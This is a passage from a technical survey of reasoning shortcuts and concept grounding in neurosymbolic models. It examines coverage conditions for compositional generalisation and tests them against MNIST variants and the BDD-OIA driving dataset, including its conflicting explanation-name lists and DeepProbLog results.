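Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, added pairs step by step to MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4. They kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and averaged the results over ten runs. They tested NeurASP, which combines neural networks with a form of logic programming, both with the general rule of addition and with rules that list particular pairs. They also tested their own method, MatLP, which turns logical rules into matrix operations.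 The table gives the accuracy on single digits.

| Training pairs | Readings that fit, values 0 to 4 | NeurASP, general rule | NeurASP, listed pairs | MatLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 2 + 4 | 3 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| The same and 0 + 2 | 1 | 41.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| The same, 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 91.5% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| The same, 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
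| The same, 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The original pairs determine the mapping only for 0 and 1, as *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) also points out. Zeros and ones make up 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits. The first row is therefore what we would expect if the models classified those two digits correctly and the other three wrongly. Such a low average over ten runs suggests that hardly any run learned the intended mapping from images to digits.

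NeurASP with the general rule comes closest to testing coverage alone, since its rule stays the same while the pairs change. The pair 0 + 2 should be enough, because it determines the 2 and, through it, the 3 and the 4. Yet accuracy did not improve until the data also contained 0 + 3, which the equations do not require. One possible reason is that a model that already recognises zeros can treat the sum of 0 + 3 as a direct label for the 3. Without that pair, it has to learn the 2 first and then infer the 3 from 2 + 3.

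In the other two columns, the rules change along with the data. In the worked example for MatLP, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the first digit to be a 2 and the second a 3, which is stricter than addition requires. Taken literally, such rules would be enough to identify the 2, 3 and 4 even with the original four pairs, and the 41% in the first row would then be a failure of training.

DeepProbLog's accuracy was 0.2% in all five cases, and Logic Tensor Networks' was 19.1%. Missing pairs can't explain these scores, because any model that applies addition and gets the sums 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 right must read zeros and ones correctly, and so score at least 41%. These two models hadn't learned to predict the labels after the five passes through the data that Takemura and Inoue allowed, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of coverage.

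## Does a correct grounding carry over to combinations never seen?

The models that failed on MNIST-EvenOdd misidentified the digits in pairs that had each appeared hundreds of times in training. A model can also identify the concepts correctly in every combination in its training data and make mistakes only on new combinations.

Suppose the driving data contain 00, 01 and 10, with the pedestrian first and the red light second. The swapping map misreads 01 and 10, which are in the data, and happens to read 11 correctly. Three other maps read all the training scenes correctly and misread only 11:

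| Output for 11 | Label under the stopping rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | go | The car runs a red light with a pedestrian in front of it |
| 01 | stop | The car stops, but the ambulance drives on in an emergency |
| 10 | stop | Both vehicles stop, for an incomplete reason |

Concept labels on the training images would rule out the swap but not these three errors, because no training image shows 11. The identifiability theorem for unrestricted extractors doesn't rule them out either, since it covers only images the training distribution can produce. A factorised extractor can't make these errors, because its detectors respond to each 1 in 11 as they do in 10 and 01.

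A correct grounding carries over to a new combination only if something about the model or the images ties that combination to the ones already seen. Much of the research on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, gives the model the true concepts during training, so those results concern only errors on new combinations.

### Weaker conditions than full coverage

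Add a third concept to the driving task, whether the traffic light shows an arrow. There are now eight combinations, written in the order pedestrian, red, arrow. Several conditions ask for less than all eight:

| Condition | Small support that meets it |
|---|---|
| Every single value occurs | 000, 111 |
| Compositional support, with the traffic light as one component | 000, 001, 010, 111 |
| Every pair of values occurs | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
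| Full product of all values | all eight |

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, define compositional support. They divide a scene into components, such as objects, and require the training data to contain every setting of each component that can occur in the test data. Here the traffic light is a component with four settings (red or not, arrow or not), and all four occur in the second row. If each concept is its own component, the condition only requires the training data to contain every value of each concept.

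In the first two rows, pedestrians appear only at red lights, which allowed the pedestrian detector to stay permanently off. The third row excludes that pattern because 101 shows a pedestrian without a red light.

The last condition is a special case of factorised support, which means that concept values that each occur somewhere in the data also occur together in every combination. Factorised support doesn't require every possible value to occur, so a dataset of only empty streets has it.

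Another small design starts from one reference combination and changes one concept at a time, giving 000, 100, 010 and 001. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves that no smaller support can isolate the effect of every value by comparing combinations that differ in one attribute. The first combination shows one value of each concept, and each further one can add at most one new value. With n_k values for concept k, the minimum is therefore

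1 + Σ_k (n_k − 1)

This is 19 for pairs of digits. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in BDD-OIA, it is 22, out of about 2.1 million conceivable combinations.

These conditions don't replace the label equations. In the two-concept task, 00, 01 and 10 form such a design around the empty street, and 11, 01 and 10 form one around the joint scene. The two designs are equally informative with concept labels, but if the only labels are "stop" and "go", only the first determines the grounding of a factorised extractor.

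### Drawing scenes from their parts

Wiedemer and colleagues add an assumption about how images arise. Each component has its own drawing function φ, and a composition function C combines the drawings into an image:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Here z_k contains the properties of component k. The model has to use the same C as the true process, but it learns the drawing functions from images with known properties. If the model matches the true process on the training data, it also matches it on every new combination of familiar components.

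Besides compositional support, the theorem needs what Wiedemer and colleagues call sufficient support, which matters when one object can hide another. For each setting of a component, the training images with that setting must together show the whole component, so every pixel of a background object has to be visible in at least one of them. The theorem also has technical conditions, including smooth functions and a support that lies in an open set, which yes-or-no concepts don't satisfy.

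Each image in the experiments showed two sprites, which are simple figures with a position, shape, size and colour. In the main training set, one sprite varied freely while the other kept a fixed setting. The front sprite had two fixed settings, so that each part of the back sprite was visible in at least one of them. The table gives R², where 1 means a perfect reconstruction and a negative value means a reconstruction worse than always predicting the average.

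| Training data | Network | R², combinations like those in training | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | one network for the whole image | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One sprite fixed | one network for the whole image | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite fixed | separate drawing functions | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| One sprite fixed, some positions never shown | separate drawing functions | 0.954 | 0.895 |

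The second row isolates the failure on new combinations. The network had the correct properties of both sprites and reproduced the training images well, but it failed when both sprites differed from their fixed settings. In the last row, the errors were concentrated at exactly the positions missing from training. When the sprites were always so close together that parts of the back one were never visible, R² over all combinations fell to 0.589 and varied widely between runs.

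The sufficient-support condition isn't strictly necessary, since a version with transparent layers reached 0.979 even though no training set could meet the condition for it. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that coarse or incomplete information about the factors during training worsened generalisation to new combinations. It tentatively suggests that such information may effectively fragment the support.

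### Additive images and the problem of occlusion

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, make a stronger assumption about images but don't need concept labels. Their decoder, the network that turns learned factors back into an image, is a sum with one term per block of factors:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

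The network learns by reconstructing images. If the true process is also additive and sufficiently nonlinear, and the support is a connected region, perfect reconstruction separates the blocks. The decoder then also generates correct images for every combination of individually observed block values, even if those values never occur together in the data. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

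One test of the additive decoder used images of two balls that move up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half, so the pairs of heights seen in training formed an L shape, much like a continuous version of 00, 01 and 10. On images of the missing combination, the learned factors matched the true heights with an average score of 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for an ordinary one. Only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half.

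Several things stand between this theorem and the driving task:

- The support has to be a solid region, so the theorem doesn't apply to discrete concepts.
- The method finds the blocks but not their names, so the pedestrian and the red light could still be swapped.
- The Cartesian product can contain impossible scenes, such as two balls in the same place. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a study of language-model reasoning, avoid this by leaving incompatible combinations out of the target set.

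Occlusion is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 when it shows the road, 0.7 when it shows a pedestrian and 0.4 when it shows a van. An additive decoder that is correct for the empty road, the pedestrian alone and the van alone must give the pixel a brightness of 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9 when both are present. If the van is in front, the correct value is 0.4. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that additive decoders can't represent occlusion, and in their experiments with balls that moved in two dimensions they removed every image that contained it. Additivity might roughly hold for a pedestrian and a traffic light in different parts of the frame, but it doesn't hold for a busy street, where objects block one another.

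The framework of Wiedemer and colleagues suits a street scene better, because the composition function C can place near objects in front of far ones. But the framework requires C to be known, and for a real street C must account for shadows, reflections and headlights as well as depth. Training data in which a pedestrian is always half hidden behind parked cars would also violate the framework's sufficient support condition.

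Both theorems are about generating an image from its factors, whereas a concept extractor infers concepts from an image. One could search for the concepts that would generate a given image, but this identifies them only if different combinations produce different images. That condition fails when a pedestrian is completely hidden, because the image would look the same without the pedestrian.

### Adding energies instead of pixels

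Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work with discrete attributes and assume that probabilities, not pixels, combine in a simple way. Each attribute value has an energy function, which is low for images that fit the value, and the energies add up:

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂) − …)

For the driving task, this fixes the distribution of images for the unseen scene:

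p(x | 11) ∝ p(x | 10) · p(x | 01) / p(x | 00)

The same arithmetic determines which unseen combinations a correct grounding can carry over to. If each combination is written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each attribute value, the list for the unseen combination must be a weighted sum of the seen lists. The weights may be negative but must add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of such combinations the discrete affine hull and prove that extrapolation beyond it is impossible in general. In the driving task, 11 is in the hull of 10, 01 and 00, with weights of +1, +1 and −1. If the data contain only 00 and 11, no choice of weights gives 01 or 10, even though each attribute value occurs in the data.

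With two attributes, one can find the hull from a graph that joins two values whenever they occur together in training. A new combination belongs to the hull if a path connects its two values. In MNIST-EvenOdd, with left and right digits as separate attributes, the 16 ordered training pairs extend to only 24 of the 100 possible pairs. For example, 0 + 6, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 put 0 + 8 in the hull, but no path connects an even digit to an odd one. A shared reader that has learned the digits correctly would handle all 100 pairs, so sharing one network covers more combinations than additive energies do.

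A small random sample can be enough for the hull to include every combination. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, for m attributes with d values each, the hull of 2c(md + d ln d) combinations drawn uniformly at random includes all dᵐ with a probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. For ten attributes with ten values each, the formula gives about 4,900 combinations out of ten billion for a probability of 95%. However, combinations on real streets don't occur uniformly at random, and the graph may be connected only through rare ones.

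The CRM method trains a classifier on images with labelled attributes, then calculates a correction for the unseen combinations, treating all combinations as equally likely at test time. In most experiments, one combination was removed from the training and validation data but kept in the test data. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any combination, averaged over the choice of which one to remove.

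| Dataset | Standard training | Best of three other corrections | CRM | CRM, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

Waterbirds is close to the driving task, with two types of bird on two types of background. The correction matters a great deal there, since CRM scored 55.7% without the calculated part. But a missing combination still lowers accuracy in every row. NICO++ has up to 360 combinations, some of which were already missing from the dataset. CRM reached only 40.3% on it, compared with 35.3% for standard training.

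Occlusion is compatible with additive energies if vans hide pedestrians equally often at red lights and elsewhere, because the pedestrian's energy can account for the uncertainty. The assumption fails when the amount of occlusion depends on the combination. Suppose a pedestrian leaves a clear outline in 90% of images without a red light but in only 60% of images with one, because waiting cars partly block the view. Suppose also that something else produces such an outline in 5% of images without a pedestrian, whatever the light. The formula uses 00, 01 and 10 to predict an outline in 90% of the joint scenes. A missing outline at a red light would then count as about four times stronger evidence against a pedestrian than it is.

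### What the network's representation must look like

The theorems so far start from an assumption about images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) instead assumes that a model generalizes successfully and derives what this requires of its embeddings. The model is a network that turns an image into an embedding, with a linear classifier for each concept on top. The classifiers train on a reference combination and the combinations that differ from it in one concept. The paper assumes that they then classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever reference is used.

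Under standard training with yes-or-no concepts, a correct grounding can carry over to unseen combinations only if each embedding is a sum of one part per concept and changes in different concepts point in perpendicular directions. In the driving task, the embedding of 11 then equals the embedding of 10 plus that of 01 minus that of 00, the same arithmetic as in the affine hull. Uselis and colleagues found that large pre-trained image models such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly have this structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. An engineer could test an extractor's backbone by comparing the predicted embedding of 11 with the actual one, but this requires images of the joint scene.

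Real concepts may interact, and then the parts can't be learned separately. According to *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model can generalise to "peacock eating rice" if it has learned the relevant interaction from another example, such as "chicken eating rice". The fewer concepts a part depends on, the easier it is to find a suitable example. If a pedestrian's appearance depends on darkness but not on the traffic light, the training data must include pedestrians at night, but not with every traffic light colour.

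### Encouraging a factorised support

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) uses coverage as a training signal for networks that learn separate factors from unlabelled images. Earlier methods assumed that the true factors were statistically independent, which is unrealistic when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Roth and colleagues assume only that every combination of factors is possible, however rare.

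Their criterion, HFS, looks at two learned factors at a time. It forms every recombination of the values in a batch of images, measures how far each is from the nearest pair that actually occurs, and takes the largest distance. The penalty is the sum over all pairs of factors:

Σ_{i<j} max over recombinations (a, b) of [ distance from (a, b) to the nearest observed (z_i, z_j) ]

A batch with only (0, 0) and (1, 1) has a penalty of 1, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing. Adding those two reduces it to 0. A reconstruction loss keeps the network from reducing the penalty by giving every image the same output.

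Roth and colleagues added HFS to the β-VAE, a standard method for learning separate factors. The table gives median scores out of 100 for how well the learned factors separate the true ones. In the correlated data, one factor is correlated with all the others.

| Dataset | Uncorrelated, β-VAE | Uncorrelated, with HFS | Correlated, β-VAE | Correlated, with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 | 91.2 | 38.0 | 63.5 |
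| DSprites | 32.2 | 49.9 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 | 32.8 | 11.8 | 16.1 |

HFS helps in every case, but correlation still lowers the scores considerably. In theory, the support remains factorised, because the correlated distribution gives every combination a positive probability. But in the table's correlated setting, for two factors scaled from 0 to 1, opposite extremes are only about four millionths as likely as matching values, so a finite dataset will usually lack many of these combinations.

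When a combination really is missing, the support criterion can favour a shortcut. With 00, 01 and 10 in the driving data, the intended extractor produces those three outputs and has a penalty of 1, because 11 never occurs. The merging map, which reports every pedestrian as a red light, produces only 00 and 01, which form a full product, so its penalty is 0. A reconstruction loss would count against the merging map, since a decoder can't reconstruct a pedestrian from "red light" alone. Even with full coverage, the support criterion can't rule out the swap, because exchanging the names of two factors leaves the product unchanged.

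Lachapelle and colleagues later pointed out that methods of this kind need a product-shaped support to handle dependent factors. Their additive decoder separated the two balls on the L-shaped data, which lacks such a support, but this required assuming that the images were additive.

### Puzzles with new digits and new rules

Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, ask whether a neuro-symbolic model that has learned its symbols can also use them in new ways. They trained versions of Logic Tensor Networks on images of number puzzles. The baseline, which they call "grounding-only", predicts the whole solution in one step. Their own model, iLTN, revises its solution over several steps, and the training loss applies at every step. Both recognised about 95% of the training digits. Each test used 50 puzzles:

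| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Baseline, solved | iLTN, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues from the digits 0 to 4 | Clues from the digits 5 to 9 | 8% | 62% |
| Sudoku, where digits must differ | KenKen, which adds arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Easy strategies | Hard strategies with longer chains of steps | 4% | 36% |

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 51.2% for iLTN, although these three results average 50%. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for compositional generalisation but not sufficient. A third version, which received the correct symbols as input and trained only on the reasoning, satisfied fewer constraints than the full iLTN, scoring 0.45 against 0.76. Shahid and Rothe interpret this difference as a benefit of learning perception and reasoning together.

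The large differences between the models are weak evidence about unseen combinations of familiar concepts. The first test uses digits that never appeared as clues in training, so it fails even the weakest condition, that each individual value occurs there. It also departs from the paper's definition of compositional generalisation, which requires the same basic elements in training and testing. The other two tests change the rules or the length of the reasoning. The baseline isn't trained on grounding alone, because its loss compares the predicted puzzle solution with the correct one. The tests therefore mainly compare solving a puzzle in one step with solving it in several.

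In the first test, both models classified almost none of the new digits correctly, yet iLTN solved 31 of the 50 puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that the network placed different digits in separate clusters, which was enough to tell whether two digits differed. This is sufficient for the Sudoku rule, because any consistent renaming of the digits still satisfies it. The stopping rule has the same problem, since it is still satisfied when the pedestrian and red light are swapped.

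The rules in the driving task are fixed, so if the extractor reads 11 correctly, the output is always "stop" and the reasoning step needs no further training. A direct test would be to train the extractor on 00, 01 and 10, use concept labels to confirm that it reads those scenes correctly, and then test it on 11, a pedestrian at a red light. None of the three puzzle tests does this.

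## Do driving datasets contain the combinations that grounding needs?

The driving task has so far had two or three concepts. It is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset with 21 concepts and almost 23,000 photographs of real streets. Researchers have trained neuro-symbolic models on BDD-OIA using only the action labels, so it is a natural dataset for checking whether the coverage conditions hold outside toy examples.

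### Crowded streets and four actions

Xu, Yang and colleagues built the dataset for *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos. Drivers spend most of their time moving forward, so the researchers kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. That left 22,924 five-second clips. Their experiments use only the last frame of each clip, which gives 16,082 training, 2,270 validation and 4,572 test images. An image shows 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles on average, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K.

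Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which of four actions were possible in the BDD-OIA images: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left (or changing lanes to the left), and turning right (or changing lanes to the right). Several actions can be possible at once, so these labels give much more information than a record of what the driver did. When Xu and colleagues instead used the cars' motion sensors to label BDD100K, they got only 111 left turns and 94 right turns in 11,236 training images. In BDD-OIA, the workers marked a left turn as possible in 5,902 images and a right turn in 6,541.

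Of the 22,924 images, 12,491 are labeled "forward" and 10,432 are labeled "stop", one fewer in total than the number of images. If no image has both labels, exactly one has neither, and this matters for grounding.

The workers also chose from 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". Neuro-symbolic researchers use these explanations as the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues say 20 in one place, but they list 21, so the 20 is probably a mistake.

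### One list of numbers, two lists of names

Xu and colleagues counted how often each explanation occurs. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 21 numbers in the same order, but with a different list of explanation names. The table shows the nine explanations for moving forward and stopping. The last column gives the F1 score that the 2026 network reached after training on labels for all the explanations.

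| Explanation | Images, Xu and colleagues | Images, Hosseini Azad and colleagues | F1 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light is green | 7,805 | 4,838 | 0.537 |
| Follow traffic | 3,489 | 7,805 | 0.664 |
| Road is clear | 4,838 | 3,489 | 0.528 |
| Traffic light (stop) | 5,381 | 5,255 | 0.795 |
| Traffic sign | 1,539 | 455 | 0.250 |
| Obstacle: car | 233 | 5,381 | 0.602 |
| Obstacle: person | 163 | 1,539 | 0.509 |
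| Obstacle: rider | 5,255 | 233 | 0.114 |
| Obstacle: other | 455 | 163 | 0 |

The 2026 names are much more believable. With the 2020 names, cars block the way in only 233 images and riders in 5,255, although the average image contains almost 12 vehicles. The six explanations for left turns also occur 2,536 times in total and the six for right turns 24,941 times, even though about equally many images allow each turn. With the 2026 names, these totals are 13,809 and 13,668.

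A pedestrian is probably a reason to stop in 1,539 images (7% of the dataset) rather than 163, but the neuro-symbolic papers reprint the 2020 version.

### A pedestrian who is in the way

The annotations record reasons for the car's actions, not everything visible. Most images contain several pedestrians, but "obstacle: person" applies to at most 7% of images. The car can move forward in more than half of all images, so a rule that it must stop whenever a pedestrian is visible would be wrong most of the time. A rule that it must stop for "obstacle: person" is correct only if the concept means that a pedestrian is in the car's way.

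This makes the concept harder to read from a single frame. An ordinary pedestrian detector would respond in most of the images, but the concept extractor must also judge whether the person is about to step onto the road. The theory assumes that the image determines the true concepts, which is less certain here than for handwritten digits.

It also limits what anyone can learn about coverage from the annotations. When a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at a red light, a worker may give only the pedestrian or only the light as the reason for stopping. If a pedestrian blocks the car at a green light, a worker who marks "stop" has little reason to choose "traffic light is green", since that explains moving forward. Hosseini Azad and colleagues list the pairs of action and explanation that make sense together, and their list pairs a green light only with moving forward. The dataset might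 therefore contain such a scene without the annotations showing the combination. The scene would still help train a model on action labels, because that training uses only the image and the label "stop".

### The rules

Bortolotti and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues describe the rules for moving forward and stopping. The rules for turning are also in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). In words, they are:

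- The car can move forward if the light is green, there is traffic to follow or the road is clear.
- It must stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle.
- It can't both stop and move forward, a light can't be both red and green, and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.
- It can turn left if at least one of three things permits it (a left-turn lane, a traffic light that allows the turn, or a car in front that is turning left) and none of three things prevents it (no lane on the left, an obstacle there, or a solid line). Right turns work the same way.

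Taken literally, these rules contradict each other when a pedestrian is in the way at a green light, because the green light means that the car can move forward and the pedestrian means that it must stop. This is the scene that would rule out swapping pedestrians and red lights, so rules that forbid it would remove the most useful example.

The rules that researchers actually used seem to be more lenient. Marconato and colleagues count 280 concept combinations that lead to "stop". The six reasons to stop can form only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations on their own, so at least 217 of the 280 must also contain a reason to move forward, which the reason to stop overrides.

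### About one percent of the combinations

Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ = 2,097,152 conceivable combinations. Even if every image in BDD-OIA had a different combination, the dataset would contain only 1.1% of them, and the training set 0.8%.

The rules exclude some of these combinations. Marconato and colleagues allow 288 combinations of the nine concepts about moving forward and stopping, of which 280 are for "stop", seven for "forward" and one for neither. Each of the two turns adds six concepts with 64 combinations, so the total is 288 × 64 × 64 = 1,179,648, and the dataset could contain at most 1.9% of them. If the rules are applied literally, at most 1 + 7 + 63 = 71 combinations of the first nine concepts remain, which raises the limit to 7.9%.

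The true figure must be lower, because many images share a combination. The dataset also contains duplicates and images without usable annotations. After removing both, *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) kept 11,300 images, just under half the original number.

As in the smaller tasks, these percentages are a poor guide to grounding, even though they look alarming. The table compares BDD-OIA with the conditions from the earlier sections.

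| Condition | Requirement for the 21 concepts | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value occurs | Each concept is present in some images and absent in others | Met, since the rarest concept occurs in 150 images |
| One reference combination and one change for each concept | 22 combinations | Counts of single concepts can't settle it |
| Every pair of values occurs | Up to 840 pairs of values, minus those the rules exclude | Counts of single concepts can't settle it |
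| Factorised extractor, given rules | A few dozen particular scenes at most | Counts of single concepts can't settle it |
| Unrestricted extractor, only the intended map fits | All permitted combinations, each with its own label | Impossible, with at most 22,924 combinations and 12 labels |

The last row has 12 labels because there are three possibilities for moving forward and stopping, and each of the two turns doubles that number. No amount of extra driving footage would meet this condition, because more than a million permitted combinations share these 12 labels.

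A smaller dataset, nu-AR, doesn't even meet the first condition. It uses the same four actions and 21 explanations to label 1,502 images from nuScenes, another driving dataset. According to Hosseini Azad and colleagues, two of the explanations never occur in it, and a traffic sign is a reason to stop in only two images.

### The scenes that would separate the concepts

For a factorised extractor, the stopping rule works like the two-concept version, but with six detectors. Seven kinds of scene are enough to ground them: one with no reason to stop, and one for each reason on its own. Grounding "pedestrian" therefore requires images in which a pedestrian is the only reason to stop, with no red light, no stop sign and no car in the way.

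If the architecture doesn't determine which output responds to which object, the data must also include scenes with a pedestrian at a green light, as in the smaller version of the task.

We can't tell from the published counts how many such images there are, because Xu and colleagues and Hosseini Azad and colleagues count single concepts, not pairs. By the more believable figures, 1,539 images have a pedestrian as an obstacle and 5,255 have a red light, and the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 1,539 images. These figures therefore don't establish how strongly pedestrians and red lights are correlated in BDD-OIA. People often cross when cars have a red light, which would strengthen the correlation. But they also cross in front of turning cars and in the middle of the block, and a dataset of busy streets may contain many such scenes.

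Anyone with the annotation files could quickly count the pairs. But the count of pedestrians without a red light would be too high if workers sometimes gave only the pedestrian as the reason for stopping when the light was also red.

The concepts for moving forward have a different problem. Suppose the rules allow "follow traffic" together with a reason to stop, and the "follow traffic" detector is always on. The output is still correct in "forward" images, because one reason to move forward is enough, and in "stop" images, because a reason to stop overrides it. The green-light detector could then be always off without causing any label errors. Only an image with neither label would expose the "follow traffic" mistake, and BDD-OIA seems to have one such image among almost 23,000. That combination is practically missing, much as the empty street was in the worst case of the two-concept task.

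The simplified task in the overview by Marconato and colleagues avoids this problem, because the car can go only at a green light. The full rules are more realistic, but they make the labels less informative about green lights.

For turns, the useful scenes contain both a reason to turn and a reason not to. A scene with a solid line provides evidence about the solid-line detector only if the car could otherwise have turned, for example because the traffic light allows it. If nothing in the scene permits the turn, the label is "no" whether or not the detector responds to the line.

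### What DeepProbLog learned

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA in 2023. An object detector, already trained on everyday photographs and on BDD100K, turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and one network predicted all 21 concepts from them. These numbers probably contained much of the information needed to tell a pedestrian from a red light, because the detector had already learned to find objects such as people and cars.

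The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column is the standard deviation of the concept score.

| Training | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts | Variation in concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.062 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 | 0.003 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 | 0.001 |
| Action labels, concept labels and entropy penalty | 0.683 | 0.617 | 0.001 |
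| Concept labels only, rules added afterwards | 0.648 | 0.603 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the label score has a standard deviation of 0.001, and the concept score's is 62 times as large. Different runs evidently reached the same label quality with different concepts, as we would expect if the labels don't determine the grounding.

Confusion matrices for the training set show the grounding errors more directly. Each row is a true concept combination and each column a predicted one, so a model with the right grounding would have all its entries on the diagonal. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination for certain actions, whatever the true combination was. This resembles the merging map, which maps every pedestrian to a red light. With concept labels, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal, except for left turns.

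A single network predicts all the concepts, so the extractor is close to unrestricted, and an enormous number of maps fit even with full coverage. Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps for moving forward and stopping, or about 10⁶⁹¹. With both turns included, the total is about 10⁹⁰³. Even that total is too low for a network that takes the whole image as input, because it treats the three groups of concepts separately. Such a network could, for instance, misread lane markings only when the light is red.

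### The trouble with left turns

Marconato and colleagues attribute the exception for left turns to poor annotations. Many images that allow a left turn have none of the concepts that would permit it marked as present. In the published counts, workers marked a left turn as possible in 5,902 images, but with the 2020 names, the three reasons that permit it occur only 1,404 times (154 + 885 + 365). At least 76% of the images that allow a left turn therefore have none of these reasons annotated. With the 2026 names, the figure is at least 81%.

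An extractor that reproduced these annotations perfectly would wrongly rule out most left turns. This could explain why concept labels lowered DeepProbLog's label score from 0.714 to 0.682. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict both actions and explanations, with no rules linking them, explanation labels raised the average F1 on actions from 0.632 to 0.718. The labels helped there because the network could predict a left turn without predicting a reason for it. DeepProbLog has to derive the turn from its concepts, so errors in the annotations become errors in its predicted labels.

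Marconato and colleagues observed that networks tended to predict that every left-turn concept was absent, but had no such tendency for right turns. This suggests that their experiments used the 2020 names. With those names, all six left-turn concepts are rare and all six right-turn concepts are common, which would produce this pattern. With the 2026 names, the reasons that permit a right turn are also missing from at least 78% of the images that allow one, so right turns should have caused similar trouble.

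If those names are wrong, some rules refer to the wrong annotations. For example, "front car turning left", which permits a left turn, would appear as "no lane on the left", which prevents it. Such a mistake would be almost impossible to detect from the rules for stopping, because both lists contain the same six reasons to stop in the same six places, in a different order, and each reason is sufficient for "stop". Exchanging their names leaves the label unchanged, whether a trained network or a person exchanges them. Comparing the annotation files with a few dozen images would show which names are correct.

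### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used prototypes to reach a concept F1 of 0.16 on BDD-OIA. This was more than twice the score of the best baseline, which must therefore have been below 0.08. Their method also reduced concept collapse by more than half compared with both baselines. Concept collapse measures how few different concept combinations a model uses, and a high value is typical of a merging map.

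Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network has no logical rules and is trained with labels for all 21 explanations. It first predicts the actions, then uses those predictions and the image features to predict the explanations. Its average F1 on explanations was 0.384, compared with 0.208 for the original 2020 network. On actions, it scored 0.707, slightly below the 2020 network's 0.718.

The researchers also introduced a joint score that counts a prediction as correct only when both the action and its explanation are correct. The new network scored 0.487. They interpret this as the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases, although an average F1 score doesn't measure a share of cases. When they gave the network the correct actions instead of its own predictions, its F1 on explanations, averaged over images, rose from 0.551 to 0.607. Having the correct actions therefore makes the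 explanations somewhat easier to predict, but most of the difficulty remains.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable. For CBM-AUC, a concept bottleneck model with some additional unnamed concepts, Marconato and colleagues report a concept F1 of 0.621, while Hosseini Azad and colleagues report 0.342. The two groups may average the scores differently. Similarly, DeepProbLog's score of 0.394 from 2023 doesn't show that it grounds concepts better than the prototype method, which scored 0.16.

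### Traffic scenes made to order

Researchers can't easily add missing combinations to real photographs or be sure that the annotations are correct. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore created SDD-OIA, a synthetic dataset with the same actions, concepts and rules. Their generator chooses actions with equal probability, then picks concepts that lead to those actions. It places matching objects at a crossroads and renders the scene in 3D. The standard version has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 each for validation and testing, and 1,000 for a test under different conditions.

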